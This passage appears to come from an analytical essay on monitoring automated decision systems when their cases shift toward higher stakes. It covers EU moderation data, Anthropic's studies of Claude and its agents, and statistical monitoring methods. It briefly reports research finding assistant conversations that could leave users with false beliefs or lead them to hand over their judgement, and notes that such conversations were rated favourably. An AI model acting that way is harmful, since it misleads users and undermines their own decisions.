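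Rules about repeat offences can magnify the change. Suppose the platform suspends anyone who has three videos removed in a month, and the classifier wrongly removes 5% of permitted videos. Someone who posts five permitted videos a month has about a 0.1% chance of a wrongful suspension. If war reaches her city and she posts 30, her chance is about 19%. Posting six times as many videos makes her risk about 160 times as high, even though the classifier's error rate hasn't changed. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. In practice, the classifier would probably make the same mistake repeatedly on similar footage, so the real figures would differ.

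### What the EU's moderation database records

The European Union has a large public record in which to look for such a change. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to send users a statement of reasons when they restrict a post or an account. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must describe the restriction and the facts and rules behind it, and disclose whether the platform used automation. Platforms also send the statements, without personal data, to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. In one six-month snapshot, the database held 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms, which marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

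*Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that the database has separate fields for restrictions on visibility, payments, use of the service and accounts. A researcher could therefore calculate each week's share of suspensions, which is close to a decision mix. But the database leaves out police referrals, the most serious decision in the ranking, because they aren't one of these restrictions. It also records a removal the same way whether the video showed a war crime or a scene from a horror film.

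Tessa and colleagues used the database to look for changes around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. They analysed 1.58 billion statements that eight platforms submitted for March to October. Neither the number of decisions nor the time platforms took to make them changed much. However, these trends don't measure severity, so a platform could have replaced many warning labels with suspensions without changing either trend.

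A change in severity can be hard to interpret, as one day in the same data shows. On 10 May 2024, TikTok suspended accounts on a mass scale, which would look like a sharp shift toward high-stakes decisions on a chart of its decision mix. TikTok's stated reasons were too general for the researchers to work out what had happened. A wave of fake accounts may have arrived, or TikTok may have used a new tool to remove old ones. Only the wave of fake accounts could fit the definition. That day's records also include about 12,000 statements in which TikTok appears to have moderated posts before publication.

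The clearest election-related spike came on 11 September, when LinkedIn acted against many comments containing election misinformation. People had posted the comments about 45 days earlier, and human moderators made almost all the decisions, so an unchanged classifier receiving different posts can't be the main cause of the spike.

The information about automation is often unreliable too. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the platforms' half-yearly reports. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in those reports but marked none of their statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, although it supposedly made them almost as soon as the posts appeared. YouTube reported taking about 30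 million actions against users' content on its own initiative, but only about 170,000 appeared in the database.

Even perfect statements would not settle whether the system was the same as before, because they don't give the model's version or its cutoff.

### Why the accuracy figures don't help much

The database doesn't record whether a decision was right. Platforms publish accuracy figures in their half-yearly reports, but a six-month average hides any change in accuracy during a few weeks of war or rioting. Trujillo and colleagues collected these figures, some of which are very strange.

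| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

If YouTube's three figures describe the same set of content, about 1.1% of it broke the rules, and the system caught roughly one violation in 670. A system that removed nothing would have had practically the same accuracy. But the figures may not describe the same content. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, points out that EU rules don't define how platforms should calculate accuracy. A platform could count every decision as correct unless a user successfully appealed it.

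Appeals provide some evidence. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions in the DSA's first two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. That 30% isn't the error rate for all decisions, because most people never appeal and those who do may have better cases.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest treating successful appeals as a minimum count of wrongful removals. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals on the original evidence. If the reversals were justified, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, however few people appealed, so the platform missed its target if it aimed for a maximum error rate of 3%. But if it reverses only 10,000, the true error rate could be 1%, 5% or more. Successful appeals can therefore show that accuracy is poor, but not that it has stayed level.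 They may be especially uninformative in a war, when people who have lost their homes or internet connections are less likely to appeal.

Independent checks are also weak for suspensions, one of the most serious decisions. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and platforms. Its *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026) states that platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the necessary content in the vast majority of suspension cases.

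### Two crises in which companies changed the system

In 2020, YouTube removed far more videos after the pandemic kept many of its human reviewers at home. Its software normally picks out suspicious videos for people to check. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company let the software remove more videos without a human check because the alternative was to remove fewer harmful ones. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that removals rose from 5.6 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second.

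This case doesn't meet the definition because YouTube changed how it made decisions, knowingly accepting lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. The main cause was a shortage of reviewers, not a change in the videos. Removals and appeals both doubled, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%, so YouTube restored about four times as many videos. Users appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so YouTube restored less than 1.5% of the removed videos. The share of wrong removals could be much higher, because users may not have appealed many of them.

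YouTube also reduced the consequences of mistakes. It normally gives users strikes for breaking its rules, but it stopped doing so for most removals that no human had reviewed. Counting removals alone would therefore exaggerate how much more severe its decisions became.

Meta's case is closer because the posts themselves changed. After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 and Israel's military response, violent and graphic posts surged on Facebook and Instagram. Meta then lowered the score at which its classifier automatically removed such posts from Israel and Gaza. It had not restored the old cutoffs by 11 December, according to *Al-Shifa Hospital*, a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation. The case therefore doesn't meet the condition that the model and its cutoff stay the same. Some of the extra removals would probably have happened at the old cutoff, but nobody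 has published the figures needed to count them.

In the Al-Shifa case, Meta's software removed an Instagram video that showed injured and apparently dead people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza. The software also rejected the user's appeal without any human review. Meta later accepted that the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen. The Oversight Board suggested that Meta's lower cutoff for removing content may have made matters worse. But the software rejected the appeal because it gave the video a high score, so it might have removed the video even before Meta lowered the cutoff in October. If so, this was the kind of serious mistake that an unchanged classifier would make more often in a war, though one video can't show how much more often.

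No well-documented moderation case clearly meets all four conditions. This may be partly because a crisis that changes what people post also prompts companies to change their systems, much as Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts. A platform could still estimate the effect of the change in posts alone if it had kept the classifier's scores. Meta, for instance, could count how many posts from October 2023 scored above the old cutoff and compare that with the count for September.

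### Assistants whose users choose the task

A general-purpose assistant can receive more serious cases even without a war. The same chatbot can suggest a recipe in the morning and advise someone about chest pain in the afternoon. Here, a decision is an answer that someone may act on or, for an AI agent, an action such as sending an email or making a payment. EU law places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, but the EU has no public database of assistants' decisions like the one it has for moderation, and most of the evidence comes from the companies.

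In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for ones that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to hand over personal judgements and decisions. The most common kind of severe example appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but rates were higher when people discussed relationships or health.

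The researchers also looked at conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. High-risk subjects became a larger share of these conversations, and problems became more common within those subjects, so both the mix and the error rates in Kitagawa's method got worse. The change in mix is the part that matters here, but it did not happen at steady accuracy. Problems rose particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to either model, because different people may have started giving feedback or users may have come to trust AI more.

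Their results also show why user ratings are a poor substitute for labels. Conversations with moderate or severe problems got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that used ratings to measure accuracy could see its score hold steady or rise while its assistant's advice became more harmful.

### Agents with more freedom

The risk is more direct when an assistant can act. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The typical stretch stayed at around 45 seconds, but the length that only one in 1,000 stretches exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

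Anthropic argues that better models can't be the whole explanation, because the increase was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. The figures are seven-day averages, which smooth out jumps, and a new model's effect would also look gradual if people took time to switch to it or to trust it. Anthropic was also improving the rest of the product daily, so the system was changing even between model releases.

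After mid-January, the longest stretches became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that this was because the number of users had doubled and people had returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work. If that's right, the longest stretches shortened because users and their tasks changed, without any loss of ability in the model. Faster models could also have shortened the work. A long task isn't necessarily a high-stakes one, since an agent might take an hour to tidy a hobby website but only two seconds to delete a company's customer records.

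Users also supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention. Some of the difference may arise because people who trust the tool are more likely to reach 750 sessions.

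Giving an agent more freedom is like having a loan officer stop overturning the scorecard's refusals. The agent makes more of the decisions, but the tasks may be the same as before, so this doesn't meet the condition that the cause lies in the incoming cases. Bringing the agent more serious tasks does, and the two changes can happen together. In a separate sample of requests from business customers and developers, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. If highly complex tasks rose from 10% to 30% of the total and the rest were simple, the share of actions without human involvement would rise from 15% to 19%, even if nobody changed how they supervised each kind.

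That sample contained 998,481 actions from late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half involved software engineering, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude rated the risk of each action from 1 to 10, and most scores were low. For example, showing patients' medical records to users who asked for them averaged 4.4. Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. A single sample also can't show whether the share of risky actions is growing.

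### Were people using new models or bringing new tasks?

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools built for a common standard that connects AI agents to other software. Some tools only read or analyse information, while others let an agent take action, such as editing a file or transferring money. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Most of these tools were for medium-stakes work, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast.

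This is good evidence that people were giving agents more ability to act, but much weaker evidence of a shift under an unchanged model, because many new models came out during those 16 months. Stein had download figures for only about 42,500 of the tools, and a download doesn't show whether anyone used the tool or what for. The stakes ratings are also approximate, because Stein based them on a US survey asking people in different occupations how much their decisions affect others. A tool that edits files therefore gets the same rating whether it's used on a shopping list or a medical record.

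In Stein's comparison with other usage studies, about 37% of ChatGPT use between May 2024 and June 2025 related to computing and mathematics, about the same share as for Claude in November 2025. But a single average over more than a year can't show whether users brought ChatGPT more serious tasks between model releases.

A company could investigate this by tracking the mix of requests separately for each model. Suppose high-stakes requests rise from 4% to 6% of all requests between January and June while the model stays the same. The company releases a new model in July, and the share jumps to 9% within a week, then reaches 10% by December. Three of the six percentage points came at the changeover, and the other three came while the model was unchanged.

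Even this wouldn't prove what caused each part of the rise. Publicity about the new model might attract people with more serious problems, who would have asked the old model the same questions. Some users might also take months to trust the new model with harder tasks, so part of the later rise would still be due to the release. Following only existing users would remove the effect of newcomers, but they may be the main reason the mix is changing. The company would also need to show that error rates stayed level. Errors are easier to measure in code, which can be run, than in marriage advice.

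Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, so it could make at least part of this comparison. But it can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session when customers build their own agents on its models.

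## Monitoring that takes stakes into account

A company or clinic that records its decision mix still has to decide how much change is worth investigating. Many lenders answer that kind of question with the population stability index (PSI), which compares today's shares with those of a reference period:

PSI = Σ (a_k − r_k) × ln(a_k / r_k)

Here r_k is category k's share in the reference period, a_k is its share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. A category adds nothing if its share is unchanged and a positive amount if its share rises or falls. Analysts mostly apply the formula to bands of scores or answers, but it also works for categories of decision. The table applies it to Example A, in which the clinic's callers became sicker.

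| Category | Last year | This year | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 80% | 0.012 |
| Intermediate | 9% | 15% | 0.031 |
| High-stakes | 1% | 5% | 0.064 |
| Total | | | 0.107 |

A common rule of thumb is to raise an alarm when the PSI passes 0.2, so this clinic would get none, although its expected harm is 2.6 times last year's. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* points out that the 0.2 level has no theoretical grounding. If only high-stakes calls had increased, replacing routine ones, the alarm would not have gone off until their share reached about 9.5%, when expected harm would have been four times last year's.

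Lowering the alarm level to 0.1 would catch Example A, but changes that make callers safer would also trigger the alarm. Suppose a walk-in centre opens nearby and treats most of the patients with sore wrists, so that intermediate calls fall from 9% to 2% and routine calls replace them. The PSI is then 0.111, slightly higher than in Example A, while expected harm falls from 140 to 108.5 per thousand calls. The formula has no term for what each category means. It also gives the same 0.107 if the clinic goes from this year's mix back to last year's.

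### Counting high-stakes decisions

A more direct approach is to plot the number of high-stakes decisions on a control chart, a tool from factory quality control. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes such a chart as two lines, a statistic and a limit, with an alarm the first time the statistic exceeds the limit.

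Suppose the clinic makes 2,000 decisions a week and 1% of them are normally high-stakes. It should expect 20 high-stakes decisions a week, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 4.4. The usual alarm limit is three standard deviations above the expected number, or a little over 33. If calls are independent of each other, chance alone will produce 34 or more in about one week in 400. At this year's share of 5%, the clinic would expect 100, so the alarm would almost certainly go off in the first week, before anyone had any labels.

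Smaller rises can go unnoticed for months. If the true average creeps up to 25 a week, the count has only about a 5% chance of passing the limit in any given week, so the clinic would wait about 20 weeks on average. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at catching slow rises because it adds up small excesses:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − 22.5)

Here x_t is this week's count and S_t is the running total, which can't fall below zero. The 22.5 is halfway between the normal weekly count of 20 and the 25 that the clinic wants to catch. In this invented run, the clinic's alarm goes off when the running total passes 20.

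| Week | High-stakes decisions | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 27 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 23 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 26 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 28 | 15.5 |
| 6 | 25 | 18.0 |
| 7 | 27 | 22.5 (alarm) |

No single week comes near 34. With these settings, the chart would detect a rise to 25 after about eight weeks on average, with fewer false alarms than the weekly limit.

Real calls aren't fully independent. One bus crash can produce a dozen serious calls, and winter brings more chest infections, so the clinic should expect more false alarms than calculated. It may want to compare each week with the same week in earlier years. The count also depends on how staff or software sort the calls. If someone adds a question about chest pain to the intake form, the number of high-stakes calls may jump even though the callers are no sicker.

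Neither chart shows whether harm has risen, and a count of operations would leave out the misses in Example B. The hospital can estimate those misses without labels if it trusts that sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. The share of patients the model selects is then

π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity),

where π is the base rate. With both at 90%, selecting 14% of patients implies a base rate of 5%, and selecting 26% implies 20%. The hospital could work out from the second figure that misses had probably quadrupled. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) deals with spotting this kind of change quickly as cases arrive, also without true labels. The estimate fails if the disease starts to look different, as it may in an epidemic.

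### Auditing the serious decisions more often

To find out how often its high-stakes decisions are wrong, the clinic needs labels, which may mean paying a doctor to review calls. Suppose it can afford 500 reviews. At a 1% share, 500 random calls will include about five high-stakes ones. If the model misjudges 5% of high-stakes calls, there is a 78% chance that the sample contains no high-stakes errors, and the clinic would then estimate the harm from such errors at zero. A single error would raise the estimated harm to 200 per thousand calls, when the true figure is 50. Even if the model got all five right, its error rate on high-stakes calls could still be as high as 45%.

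The clinic can do much better with the same 500 reviews by choosing more of the serious calls. A rule named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman gives the most efficient split. The number of reviews in each category should be proportional to

share of decisions × stakes weight × √(e × (1 − e)),

where e is the expected error rate. The clinic expects the same error rate everywhere, so only the share and the weight matter. They multiply to 0.9 for routine calls, 0.9 for intermediate calls and 1 for high-stakes calls, which gives about 160, 160 and 180 reviews. At 20 high-stakes calls a week, the doctor would have to review every one of them for nine weeks.

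The clinic then puts each category's error rate into the formula for expected harm, using the actual number of calls in that category. If the doctor finds errors in 5% of each category, the estimated harm is 140 per thousand calls, as before. This estimate is typically off by about 27, compared with 105 for 500 random reviews. Random sampling would need more than 7,000 reviews to be as precise.

Pooling the reviews would give the wrong overall error rate. Suppose the doctor finds 8 errors in both groups of 160 and 18 among the 180 high-stakes calls. That makes 34 errors in 500 reviews, or 6.8%, but the model's overall error rate is about 5.05%. The pooled figure is higher because high-stakes calls make up 36% of the audit but 1% of the model's work.

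The 160 reviews of routine calls are worthwhile because only a review of those calls can catch a heart attack that the sorting software has filed under "book a check-up".

### Alarms for harmful changes only

The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which ignores shifts that do little harm, works like this:

1. The user chooses how much loss to assign to each decision and how large a rise to tolerate.
2. Labelled cases from a period when the model worked well give an upper limit for its normal average loss.
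3. As labels for new cases arrive, the monitor keeps recalculating a lower limit for the average loss since then.
4. The alarm goes off when the new lower limit exceeds the old upper limit by more than the tolerated rise.

The lower limit in step 3 has to allow for repeated checking. An ordinary limit with a 10% risk of error has that risk at each check, so the chance of at least one false alarm keeps growing. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, that chance quickly passed 10% when they recalculated an ordinary limit as data came in. Their own limits, known as confidence sequences, kept the total risk below 10% however often they checked.

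They also describe a loss that depends on the true class, so that missing a disease can count for more than a false alarm. To distinguish one false alarm from another, the clinic would have to weight categories of decision instead. The test allows this as long as the loss has an upper limit. The clinic would divide its weights by 100, giving a loss of 0.01 for a routine error, 0.1 for an intermediate one and 1 for a high-stakes one. Its average loss would rise from 0.0014 last year to 0.00365 this year.

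This weighted test could take a long time to give a warning. To have an even chance of detecting this 2.6-fold rise with a simple one-off test, the clinic would need about 1,700 labelled calls from each year. If the plain error rate rose by the same factor, from 5% to 13%, about 70 from each year would be enough. The weighted test needs more because nearly all the weighted loss comes from high-stakes errors, which rise from one in 2,000 calls to one in 400, and most labelled calls contain almost no information about them. Continuous monitoring needs still more labels because its limits must be wider.

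The upper limit on the loss also rules out treating a death as infinitely bad. Podkopaev and Ramdas explain that without a limit, no sample can show how far the measured average loss is from the true average unless the user makes further assumptions.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test handles data that keep changing by averaging the loss since monitoring began, which also delays the alarm. If the clinic has 100 normal weeks followed by ten at this year's loss, the average is only 15% above normal. Restarting the test every few months shortens this delay. They also describe a version that starts a new test with each case and gives an alarm when any of the tests does.

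A clinic like this one could usually estimate expected harm sooner by combining its weekly counts with error rates from the latest audit than by waiting for a weighted test. If high-stakes calls jump from 20 to 100 a week, the estimate rises that same week. The estimate assumes that the audited error rates still apply, so a jump in the count is also a good reason to do the next audit early.

### Monitoring with few labels or none

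A monitor that has few true labels can also use labels guessed by a model. In the method from *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, a second model guesses the label of each unlabelled case, and the monitor uses the cases with true labels to correct for the guesses' average error. The researchers tested the method on a small language model that answered questions, with one true label for every 15 guessed ones. From step 200 they added questions chosen to be too hard for the model, and its average loss passed the allowed level at step 280. The monitor gave an alarm at about step 530 using only the true labels and at about step 500 using both kinds. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, the alarm came at about step 450.

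That gain is modest, and it might be smaller for high-stakes decisions because the correction relies on true labels, and a random sample of those would include very few serious cases.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, go further and use no new labels. They train a second model to estimate how wrong the first one is on each case. Using older labelled data, they pick a cutoff above which most cases actually have large errors, then count how many new cases exceed it. On four artificially shifted datasets, the method caught 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors instead caught 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, the method caught only 48% of harmful shifts, though 2% of its alarms were false.

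The guarantee against false alarms depends on the assumption that cases that look like large errors but aren't do not become more common. Suppose the clinic trained the second model to estimate weighted harm instead of plain error. High-stakes calls would then look the worst, and the count would rise with their share. But the first model gets 95% of those calls right, so the calls that look harmful but aren't would rise from 9.5 to 47.5 per thousand. That breaks the assumption. The guarantee would no longer hold, and the clinic would in effect have rebuilt its control chart.

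*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor based on imaginary bets. It does need labels, because it ranks each new prediction error by size among earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely and nobody can expect to make money by betting on them. If the bets keep winning, something has probably changed. If the alarm is set to go off when the bets have turned the starting money into 100 times as much, the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 1%.

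WATCH also adjusts to mild changes in the inputs. A separate monitor tracks only the inputs, and once it detects a change, the main monitor gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. A hospital that starts to see more young adults would compare their results mainly with those of young adults it saw earlier.

Prinster and colleagues tested their monitor, WATCH, on US medical-spending data. After the 500th of 3,000 cases, they changed the mix of people in a way that left the predictions equally reliable. Averaged over 200 runs, a standard betting monitor gave needless alarms and WATCH did not. When they then changed the relation between inputs and outcomes, which does make predictions worse, WATCH detected the change after an average of 116 cases, compared with 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's continuous test.

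That comparison somewhat overstates WATCH's advantage. When Prinster and colleagues compared versions of both methods that allow occasional false alarms over a long run, the gap shrank to 102 cases versus 111. On bike-rental data, the two were nearly equal, at 156 and 154.

WATCH would probably treat Example A as harmless. The clinic's callers changed while the model's error rates stayed the same, and Prinster and colleagues want their monitor to adapt to that kind of change. Its input monitor might still detect the change, and a clinic using WATCH could respond to that signal by checking its high-stakes share, even when the main alarm is silent.

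### What monitors miss, and what they exaggerate

A study of 1,370,742 US loans shows that monitors without labels can miss a problem completely. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) trained a simple model on Lending Club loans from 2008, then applied it to each later year's loans through 2018. Four monitors tracked the inputs, the scores and two measures of the model's confidence. In one test, he left the applications unchanged but reversed the recorded outcomes of some loans, so that defaulters counted as repayers and repayers as defaulters. He reversed 3% of outcomes in 2009, raising this to 25% by 2013 and keeping it there.

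All four monitors gave identical readings with and without the tampering in every year. Solozobov acknowledges that this had to happen because none of the monitors uses outcomes.

Even on untampered data, the PSI for the inputs was above 0.5 in every year from 2009, and the combined alarm stood at "critical" from 2011 to 2018. It was at its maximum from 2012, so it couldn't rise any further when Solozobov deliberately corrupted the inputs. Borrowers and lending standards really had changed, and the default rate rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017. But Solozobov kept 2008 as the reference throughout as a stress test, and a lender that updated its reference would get fewer alarms.

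A large shift may also do no harm. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested two unchanged general-purpose forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on three sets of road-traffic data. They tested three shifts in each set: from weekdays to weekends, from busy to quiet hours, and from some roads to others. The models forecast as well as before or better in seven of the nine cases, or in six when the researchers divided the roads differently.

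The worst failure came with one of the smaller shifts, on weekends in a dataset called LargeST-SD. Chronos-2's error rose by 29%, although the traffic figures had changed less than in either of the dataset's other two shifts. Almost all of the increase came from Saturdays, when the error rose by 67%, compared with 2% on Sundays.

Bishi and colleagues convincingly explain why the size of a shift may not match the harm it does in these models. Both models rescale each stretch of traffic by its own average and spread before they forecast. If traffic halves everywhere, the new figures are far from the old ones, but after rescaling the input looks much as it did before. The study covers only traffic and measures forecast errors, not their consequences. Its nine cases are also too few to establish whether larger shifts generally do more or less harm. Still, its suggestion to compare performance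 under known conditions, such as weekdays and weekends, resembles the clinic's separate audits of each category.

### Labels that arrive late, never or altered

A claim that accuracy is steady depends on labels, which are often poor. Solozobov gives typical label delays of 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can work with labels that arrive in late batches, but the delay also makes its warning late.

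The delay also means that a bank's current decision mix and its latest accuracy figure describe different applicants. Suppose labels take two years to arrive and the mix began to shift one year ago. The latest accuracy figure covers only applicants from before the shift, so it can't show whether accuracy has held up since. The bank has to compare mix and accuracy for people who applied in the same month, which means waiting another year for the first useful result.

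Some errors come to light sooner than others. If the clinic wrongly reassures a caller about chest pain, the caller may be in hospital by the evening, while a late check-up may do no visible harm for a year. Early labels would therefore make the share of serious errors in recent calls look unusually high. The clinic can avoid this by waiting the same length of time before checking each month's calls.

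The bank has a worse problem, because its high-stakes decisions are refusals, and it has no labels showing whether refused applicants would have repaid. A loan officer could review some of the refusals, but an officer who reads the same credit report may repeat the scorecard's mistakes. The bank could get labels by lending to a few refused applicants at random. If it gets 2,000 applications a month, refuses 340 and approves one in 50 of those anyway, it gains about 82 labels a year. About 38 of these borrowers would default, and at $8,000 a loan this could cost the bank up to about $300,000. If only 3 in 17 refusals are high-stakes, only about 14 of the labels would be for high-stakes decisions. Some of the borrowers would also be worse off than if the bank had refused them.

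Decisions based on a model's predictions can also change the labels used to evaluate it. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Staff treat everyone flagged and prevent 20 cases, so the hospital records 30 cases and calculates a precision of 30% instead of 50%. The next year, staff trust the model more, act faster and prevent 35 of 50 cases. Measured precision falls to 15%, although the model is no worse. Feng and colleagues describe the same bias for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. They add that the bias makes the model's "low-risk" predictions look better than they are.

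Checking the model only on untreated patients would mostly test it on people it rated low-risk. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) instead compares predictions with outcomes among untreated patients who had the same predicted risk, and tracks the results with a form of CUSUM chart. This works if treatment decisions depend only on the predicted risk and other recorded facts, or if any remaining bias stays constant. The paper also shows that tracking the error rate without allowing for treatment can significantly delay detection.

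Labels are probably most distorted for high-stakes decisions, since staff are likely to respond fastest to the most serious alerts. For those decisions, a hospital could ask an independent doctor to judge each alert on the information available when it went off. Doctors will disagree about some cases, but their judgements don't depend on whether the treatment worked.

Even with perfect labels, it takes time to show that accuracy is steady on high-stakes calls. To measure the error rate on these calls to within two percentage points, the clinic would need about 450 labelled examples. At 20 high-stakes calls a week, collecting that many would take more than five months.

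### Whether people will respond to more alarms

Organisations that monitor their models often get too many alarms already. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that false alarms erode trust and can lead to needless retraining. A bank would probably have stopped investigating the Lending Club alarm by its eighth year at "critical".

The arithmetic strongly supports this objection. Suppose a real shift toward high-stakes decisions reaches the clinic about once every two years and sets off one alarm, while each chart gives a false alarm once every 400 weeks. If the clinic has one chart, about four in five alarms are real. If it has 20, perhaps one for each symptom, it gets a false alarm every 20 weeks and only about one alarm in six is real, so it is sensible for staff to learn to ignore them.

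This is a good argument against charting everything separately, but a weak one against a single chart of the high-stakes share. The clinic could also make room for that chart by turning off other alarms. For instance, it could move the PSI for its inputs to a monthly report, where it might still reveal a broken data feed. Monitors that respond only to harmful changes would also help, as long as they weight errors by stakes.

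The clinic still has to choose how sensitive its one chart should be. If it lowered the weekly limit so that 29 high-stakes calls set off the alarm instead of 34, it would catch a rise from 20 to 25 a week after about four weeks on average, four weeks sooner than the CUSUM chart would. At a 5% error rate, the additional high-stakes calls in those four weeks would lead to about one extra wrong decision. The lower limit would also set off a false alarm about every 30 weeks. If checking an alarm takes one afternoon, the lower limit seems worthwhile, as long as the people checking know that most of the alarms will be false.

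## Risk limits and cutoffs when the stakes rise

If an alarm turns out to be real, someone has to decide whether to keep using the model unchanged. That is easier if the organisation has already set a risk limit, a level of error or harm above which it must change the model or stop using it. The organisation also has to choose what to measure, because some measures can't detect a shift toward high-stakes decisions.

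### Four kinds of limit

Suppose the clinic in Example A handles 8,000 calls a month. The clinic and the hospital in Example B each set four limits, all 25% above the first year's level. The clinic counts every wrong high-stakes decision as a serious error, while the hospital counts only missed disease. The hospital gives a miss a weight of 50 and an unnecessary operation a weight of 10.

| What the limit covers | Clinic: first year → second (limit) | Hospital: first year → second (limit) | Who exceeds it |
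|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% → 5% (6.25%) | 10% → 10% (12.5%) | Neither |
| Serious errors per month | 4 → 20 (5) | 4.2 → 16.7 (5.2) | Both |
| Expected harm per decision | 0.14 → 0.365 (0.175) | 1.2 → 1.8 (1.5) | Both |
| Total expected harm per month | 1,120 → 2,920 (1,400) | 1,000 → 1,500 (1,250) | Both |

An error-rate limit doesn't require weighting decisions by their stakes, and a breach usually means that the model has got worse or its cases have got harder. But if accuracy is steady, a shift toward high-stakes decisions can't cause a breach. A separate limit for high-stakes decisions wouldn't help in Example A either, because the model misjudges 5% of them in both years. It would still be worth having, because accuracy on those decisions could drop a lot without a noticeable change in the overall error rate.

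A limit on serious errors is easy to explain to patients and closer to what they care about. But it is erratic when the numbers are small. A clinic that averages four serious errors a month will make six or more in about one month in five by chance alone.

More seriously, a count limit can penalise a hospital for treating more sick people. In Example B, the hospital misses four times as many cases because four times as many of its patients have the disease, but it also finds 1,800 cases instead of 450. It would have to cut its intake from 10,000 patients to 3,125 to get back within its limit using the same model, leaving 1,375 people with the disease unscreened. A count limit makes more sense for an organisation that can take fewer cases without abandoning anyone, such as a platform deciding whether to extend automatic suspensions to a new kind of post.

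A limit on harm per decision doesn't penalise growth. If the clinic took twice as many calls with the old mix, harm per call would stay at 0.14, while total harm would double and exceed its limit. But easy cases dilute an average. The clinic could lower harm per call from 0.365 back to 0.175 by taking another 12,160 routine calls a month, without reducing the harm to people with chest pain.

Total expected harm can't be diluted in this way, and it best reflects the burden on everyone the model affects. But both harm limits depend on the weights. With *HALF*'s flatter weights of 1, 2 and 3, harm in Example A rises by only 13%, so the clinic would stay within both limits.

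None of the four limits accounts for the harm the model prevents. In Example B, a rule that switched the model off at 1,250 units a month would hurt the people it was meant to protect. It seems better to treat a breach of a harm limit as a reason to investigate and add safeguards, and to switch the model off only if a realistic alternative would do less harm.

### How strong the evidence has to be

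A risk limit applies to many decisions together, while a cutoff applies to each one. In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how strong the evidence for a hypothesis needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. This argument also bears on cutoffs.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, discusses the argument using the example of two factories. One tests a sample of polio vaccine for live virus, and the other tests a sample of roller-skate ball bearings. Even if both batches are equally likely to be good, it can be reasonable to ship the bearings and hold back the vaccine. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, uses the philosopher Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting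 or rejecting a hypothesis.

Jeffrey objected that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. A batch of vaccine might be meant for children or for pet monkeys, and no single verdict on it would suit both uses. He thought a scientist should tell the doctor and the vet how probable the hypothesis is and let each decide what to do.

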